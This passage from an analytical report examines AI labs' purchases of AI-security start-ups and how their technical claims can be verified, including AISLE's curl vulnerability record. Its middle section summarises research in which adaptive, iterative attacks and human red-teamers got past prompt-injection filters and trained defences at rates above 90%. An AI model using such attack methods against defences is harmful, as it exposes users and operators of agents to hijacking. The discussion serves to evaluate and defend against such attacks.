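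If the labs closed acquired products at a rate between the general 61% and the 82% for AI, 16 to 21 of their 26 purchases would end in the product's closure. It is too early to test this because most of the labs' deals are less than two years old and some products close much later. The labs also buy many open-source tools, which can remain in use after the buyer loses interest. But AI products go out of date quickly, so a lab might close one just because its newest model does the same job.

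### Whether buyers close products to stop competition

A buyer might also shut down a product it has acquired to protect its own. The best-known evidence comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies and checked whether work on them continued after an acquisition. It counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

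Acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were 23.4% less likely to continue than those that did not. The effect was strongest when the buyer faced few competitors and its own patent was far from expiring, because a new drug would then have cost it the most. An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to end a competing project.

They also tested more innocent explanations. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards, so hiring was an unlikely motive. The overlapping projects had shown no sign of failing before the sale. Purchases of overlapping companies also clustered just below the price at which the buyer would have had to notify the US competition authorities.

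Researchers have found much less evidence of killer acquisitions in software. Digital Regulation Platform's *M&A activity of the main digital platform providers* reports that Gautier and Lamesch identified only one possible case among the 175 purchases they studied, Facebook's 2016 purchase of Masquerade. Bottan and Gautier searched 327 purchases for products that the buyer had publicly closed in the year of the purchase or the next, while offering a similar product itself. They found nine, or about 3%. That could be too low, because they didn't screen the 156 products that had disappeared without an announcement.

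Among the labs' purchases, Vercept comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its product competed with Claude's ability to operate a computer, and Anthropic planned to close it a month after announcing the deal. But Bottan and Gautier warn that such cases need further investigation, and removing one small competitor would probably have gained Anthropic little, because OpenAI and others also offered agents that could use a computer. Promptfoo and Opaque are even less likely to meet the conditions, because they sold protection for AI systems and didn't compete with the labs' models.

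The drug results are a poor basis for predicting what labs will do, because a patent can keep rivals from copying a drug for years, whereas another start-up can often rebuild a software product within months. The labs' 26 purchases are also too few to show whether labs make killer acquisitions as often as drug companies do. At the drug companies' rate, one would expect one or two among the 26, with about a 20% chance of none.

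### Licence-and-hire deals

There seems to be no statistical study yet of deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. Only a handful of large ones are public, and most of the writing about them is legal commentary or theory.

The main dispute about acquihires is whether they harm competition. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* describes a panel at which Richter and Quillian argued that theories of harm such as talent hoarding were unlikely to hold for these deals. Richter noted that the start-up might have lacked the resources to compete anyway, and that a non-exclusive licence lets it keep operating. But a start-up like Inflection, though still free to compete, is much less able to do so without the people who left.

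The UK's competition authority investigated the Inflection deal and treated it as a merger. Benkert and colleagues think licence-and-hire deals like this one can affect the buyer, the staff and the start-up in much the same way as an acqui-hire, and may deserve the same treatment. If they are right, their model should apply to both kinds of deal. Kim's retention figures may not apply to licence-and-hire deals, because the staff receive individual job offers and can refuse them. These staff have more choice than most acquired workers, so they should stay longer if Kim's explanation is correct. Adding staff from Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf to the same LinkedIn comparison as a third group could test this.

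## How far a start-up's technical claims can be checked from outside

Records of which staff stayed and which products survived after a purchase take at least a year to build up, and they describe the buyer's behaviour more than the start-up's technology. Outsiders have to judge whether the technology worked from evidence such as user numbers, funding, papers and test results. Most of this evidence shows how widely people use the technology or believe in it. The little that measures performance is much easier to get for start-ups that find flaws in software than for those that promise to stop attacks.

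### What each public sign measures

| Sign | What it measures | How a start-up can have it without a solution |
|---|---|---|
| User numbers | Adoption | The product is free and easy to try |
| Famous customers | Somebody at the company chose to use it | One team ran a trial |
| Funding and valuation | What investors expect to earn | The market is fashionable |
| Patents | An examiner thought the idea was new | The idea is original but works badly |
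| Papers | Reviewers found the work convincing | The experiments were too easy |
| Open-source code | What the software does | Nobody has tested the code seriously |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on a fixed set of cases | The developers tuned the product to those cases |
| Competition results | Performance against rivals on the same tasks | The tasks differ from customers' problems |
| Independent tests | Performance when somebody else chooses the tasks | The testers didn't try hard enough |

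Start-ups most often advertise their user numbers and customer lists. Promptfoo's share of the Fortune 500, for example, shows how widely its tool is used but doesn't measure how many weaknesses the tool misses. Even paying customers can be badly informed. Evolv sold many schools scanners that it said used AI to detect weapons. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

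Investors can be badly informed too. The shopping app Nate raised more than $40 million after its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud, alleging that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas placed the orders by hand.

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new, non-obvious and described well enough for a specialist to build it, but they don't test how well it works. Patent offices also normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so a two-year-old start-up may have no published applications yet.

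Papers reveal more, because they describe a method and the experiments behind it. Many start-ups publish none, and investors can still value such companies highly, as they have in health care. Theranos, a blood-testing company, reached a valuation of about $9 billion while publishing almost nothing in peer-reviewed journals, and its technology did not work as advertised. Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) studied health start-ups worth more than $1 billion and found that most had little or no presence in the scientific literature. Some may have had good products and kept their results private to protect trade secrets, but outsiders couldn't tell which. Buyers of AI security are in some ways worse off than buyers of health products, because a company can sell a filter for prompt injections without any agency's approval, whereas US regulators demand evidence before it can sell a new drug.

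Benchmark scores measure performance directly, but they depend heavily on which cases are tested. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text, little better than chance. The tool was trained mainly on academic writing, so a test on academic writing would have overstated its accuracy on general text.

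Regulators can bring a case like Workado's only if a claim is precise enough to be false, such as "98% accurate". "Helps to secure your agents" is too vague. Investigations are also slow and cover few companies, so a clean record with the FTC is weak evidence that a start-up's product works.

Open-source code lets outsiders run their own tests without asking permission, though it doesn't prove anything by itself. Researchers used such tests to find that a series of published defences failed.

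### Twelve published defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the strongest evidence against taking published security claims at face value. The paper, by 14 researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

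Nasr and colleagues thought the original tests had been too easy. Some developers had used fixed collections of old attacks, and others had used general-purpose attack software with a small computing budget, without adapting it to the defence. A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

In the retest, the researchers imitated such an attacker. For each defence, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to beat it. The software generated attacks over many rounds, using the result of each to improve the next. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because software that grades attacks can also be fooled.

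| Kind of defence | Number tested | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen text for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | One failed in every case; the other failed in 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

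One of the trained models let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed, standard collection and 96% of the adapted ones. For two of the instruction-based defences, the rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. The low figures were accurate for the attacks in the collection but gave almost no indication of what a determined attacker could do.

On a set of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. An agent that withstands attacks from an automated red-teaming tool like Promptfoo's may therefore still be vulnerable to people.

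The study deliberately tested the defences against strong attackers. They had large amounts of computing power, and those attacking filters could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt, which many real attackers couldn't. The study didn't test how much damage a successful injection could do if the agent had little access, so its results aren't evidence against products that limit access instead of trying to recognise attacks. The exact percentages are also out of date, because models have changed a great deal since 2025.

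The criticism of easy tests still applies to newer products. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, while describing new protections for its browser agent. A start-up that claims to have solved the problem therefore needs much better evidence than a low failure rate on a public benchmark.

### Filters that companies sell or give away

A filter reads each message before the model does, or each answer before it goes out, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Filters are popular because a business can add one without changing its model. Two of the four filters in the study were Model Armor, a commercial Google product, and a free detector from Protect AI, a start-up that Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy in April 2025. More than 90% of the adapted attacks got past each of these two.

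The result for Model Armor is especially credible because researchers from Google DeepMind helped produce it and had no obvious reason to make a Google product look bad. The result for Protect AI shows that a company can find a buyer even though one of its products fails a hard test. But the detector dated from 2024, and Palo Alto Networks may have bought the company for its other products or its team.

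Hackett and colleagues (2025), at Lancaster University and the company Mindgard, also tested six filters, including ones from Microsoft and Meta. Some of their techniques got past a filter every time. Mindgard sells security tests for AI systems, so it benefits when filters look weak, but the study's findings agree with those of Nasr and colleagues.

Three of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are small models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, so they detect messages that resemble past attacks. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office requests, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine requests.

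Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 emails a month and ten of them contain an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless emails will stop nine attacks and about 1,000 genuine emails. Staff who check the blocked emails will find about one attack in every 112, and may well stop checking carefully. A seller who advertises only the 90% leaves out the false-alarm rate, which determines whether a business can use the filter.

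Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop careless attackers and take few resources to run. A filter, and the company that makes it, can therefore be worth buying even if the filter doesn't solve prompt injection.

### Why a flaw is easier to verify than a defence

A single example is enough to prove that a program has a flaw. The program's maintainers can run the example and see the program crash or reveal a password. But to prove that a defence works, a start-up would have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

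Testing can't prove that a filter will stop every attack, however many attacks the test includes. If a filter stops all 1,000 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three used earlier for purchase rates. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 different messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the attacker's messages resemble those in the test.

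The two kinds of claim also differ in who judges them. When a start-up reports a flaw in somebody else's program, the program's maintainers decide whether it is real. They know the code better than the start-up does, and they have good reason to reject a false report because it wastes their time. A start-up that sells a defence often chooses the test and grades the results itself.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how strict maintainers can be. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program that other software uses to send and fetch data over networks. According to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, it runs on more than 30 billion devices. In 2025, curl's maintainers handled a security report as follows:

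1. The person who found the suspected flaw described it in a private report.
2. A team of seven experienced maintainers tried to reproduce it. They dismissed most reports, and treated some as ordinary bugs with no effect on security.
3. If the flaw was real, the team agreed its severity with the finder and wrote a first correction.
4. The project published the flaw with a CVE number, a public identifier for a security vulnerability.

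The project had received almost 600 reports in just over six years, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. A start-up that gets many reports accepted has met a standard that other people set and applied.

### AISLE's record on curl

AISLE is a start-up that uses AI to find and repair flaws in software. Its results on curl are some of the best public evidence that an AI-security start-up's technology works.

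On 24 August 2026 Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system on the code. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that this produced 29 reports, and that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days. Fort works for AISLE, but anyone can look up the six in curl's *CVEs*, the project's public list, where all are rated low in severity. AISLE also says, on a page about its work for curl, that the maintainers judged only one of the 29 reports a false alarm and the others genuine minor bugs.

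Stenberg then asked AISLE for a full audit. curl's next release, on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities (Stenberg 2026, *curl 8.23.0*). In a press release, AISLE (2026) claimed credit for 18 of them, or 75%. AISLE's post about the audit also uses the figure 24, but for the vulnerabilities the audit had found, six of which were still to come.

Outsiders can check AISLE's claim of 18 vulnerabilities from its curl audit in two ways. The first is to subtract its earlier finds from its total. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found, and AISLE had counted 17 before the audit, which leaves 18. The second is to look at the finders named in the curl project's own data. For the older version 8.8.0, the project lists 14 flaws published on 14 October and credits AISLE's researchers with 11. It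 credits the other three to two individuals and a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude.

Both checks depend on the judgement of curl's maintainers, who aren't entirely neutral. AISLE presents the project as a user of its product, and AISLE's engineers have contributed dozens of changes to the code. Stenberg reports only positive experiences with them. But the project publishes a technical description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, so a sceptical programmer can check the flaws individually. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, also said he was "seeing the same" there.

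#### What the comparison with the labs is worth

Fort summed up the August result as "six to zero". Stenberg had reported that the labs' tools found nothing before AISLE started, which supports Fort's summary because AISLE couldn't have chosen a weak baseline afterwards. But the trial wasn't controlled. AISLE's own specialists ran its system, and nobody has published how much time or computing power each side used. The labs' tools may have done worse because they were run by someone less familiar with them, or because they were stopped sooner.

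Curl still had vulnerabilities after the labs' tools had stopped finding them. AISLE found six more within days, and the October release then fixed another 24. A claim that no flaws remain is as hard to verify as a claim that a defence stops every attack.

In November the labs had another turn. Anthropic runs OSS-Scanner, a free service that examines important open-source projects, and on 5 November it sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

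| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. A press release based on Anthropic's own labels could have announced nine times as many vulnerabilities as curl confirmed. For the same reason, AISLE's six accepted reports are a much more useful figure than its total of 29.

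The acceptance rates, 21% for AISLE in August (6 of 29) and 11% for Anthropic in November, can't be compared fairly because conditions changed between those dates. By November, curl's maintainers had become less willing to call a minor problem a vulnerability, and AISLE's audit had already removed many of the problems that were easier to find. Anthropic's five confirmed vulnerabilities suggest that AISLE missed some, unless they were in code that had changed since its audit.

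The number of vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of danger. All 11 of AISLE's flaws in the records for version 8.8.0 are rated low. The October release also fixed one flaw rated high, which was serious enough for the project to bring the release forward by several weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, noted that curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021. A simple count gives the high-rated flaw no more weight than a low-rated one. Stenberg has also observed that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into.

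#### Cohere's purchase

On 15 October, the day after the release, Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Cohere is a Canadian company that develops AI models, mostly for businesses and governments. Cohere did not immediately give a price, structure or closing date (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige either side to complete a sale, but by 13 November Cohere had completed the purchase, again without disclosing the terms (Scott, 2026, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*).

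The earlier count of 26 purchases covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not include Cohere's deal to buy AISLE. If Cohere counts as a frontier lab, labs have bought at least three AI-security start-ups. AISLE's 50 staff were to join Cohere, which had more than 800, and AISLE's Prague office was to become Cohere's worldwide centre for AI security. Cohere said it wanted to improve security for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a government or business runs under its own control.

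The curl project's records are much stronger evidence about AISLE's technology than Cohere's purchase is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of start-ups can do what they claim, as before, and that 30% of those would build up a record like AISLE's, but only 1% of the others would. The record then raises the probability that a start-up can do what it claims from 10% to 77% (0.03 ÷ 0.039), whereas the purchase in the earlier example raised it to only 25%. The purchase also adds little once the record is known, because Cohere could read the same record. Cohere may have learned more from its private inspection of AISLE, but outsiders know only that it still wanted to buy.

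### A test on common terms

curl's records show what AISLE found, but not what share of the existing flaws that was, because nobody knows how many there are. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest in which Trail of Bits came second, measured this share by planting flaws deliberately. Each team's system had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. All the finalists' systems worked on the same programs, and the organisers scored them in the same way.

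DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task.

The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could also count the 16 that every system missed. Trail of Bits' system found 28 flaws, at most 40% of those planted. 凤凰网 reported that 90% of the system's repairs were accurate. A start-up that publishes only its successes gives no such figures, so a high place in the contest is better evidence than a long list of discoveries.

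The flaws planted for the contest may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the systems are now more than a year old. The contest also covered only finding and repairing flaws. A comparable test of defences would need skilled attackers who adapt to each product, with prizes large enough to make them try hard. It would rank the products but couldn't prove that the winner was secure.

### A checklist applied to AISLE

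These questions apply to any start-up that claims a technical advance. AISLE's claims are unusually easy to check because so much of its work is public.

| Question | What outsiders know about AISLE | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it claim? | Its system finds flaws in real software that the labs' tools miss | Whether this is still true of the labs' newest models |
| Could an outsider prove the claim wrong? | Yes, by checking each flaw in curl's records | How many flaws the system missed |
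| Who confirmed the results? | curl's maintainers, who reject most reports | Whether private customers get similar results |
| Do they have an interest in the answer? | curl benefits from AISLE's work | Whether money changed hands, and on what terms |
| Was there a fair comparison? | Stenberg published the labs' results first | Each side's time, computing power and expertise |
| How serious were the flaws? | Nearly all those that outsiders can easily trace in curl were minor | How many an attacker would have found and used |
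| How much did people contribute? | Skilled engineers worked alongside the system | What the system finds without them |
| Does it work elsewhere? | AISLE lists 261 vulnerabilities in 67 projects | How it does on code that few people have examined before |

The last two rows probably mattered most to Cohere. If the system works mostly on its own, Cohere can run it for thousands of customers. If it relies mostly on AISLE's engineers to choose where to look and discard bad reports, Cohere has bought a very good team of 50, and could lose much of the value if they leave. Stenberg credited both the tools and "a team of skilled humans", which is consistent with either case.

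The curl records also give no evidence of whether AISLE could secure AI agents. Finding a mistake in how curl handles passwords is a different task from stopping an agent from obeying instructions in an email.

A fairly cheap experiment could answer several of the open questions. Researchers could take an old version of a program and test AISLE's system and the labs' newest tools on it, with the same time and computing budget and no human help. The program's flaws would need to have become public after the models' training ended, so that the training data could not have included them. Cohere now controls access to AISLE's system, so it would have to agree to the test and to let the researchers publish an unfavourable result.
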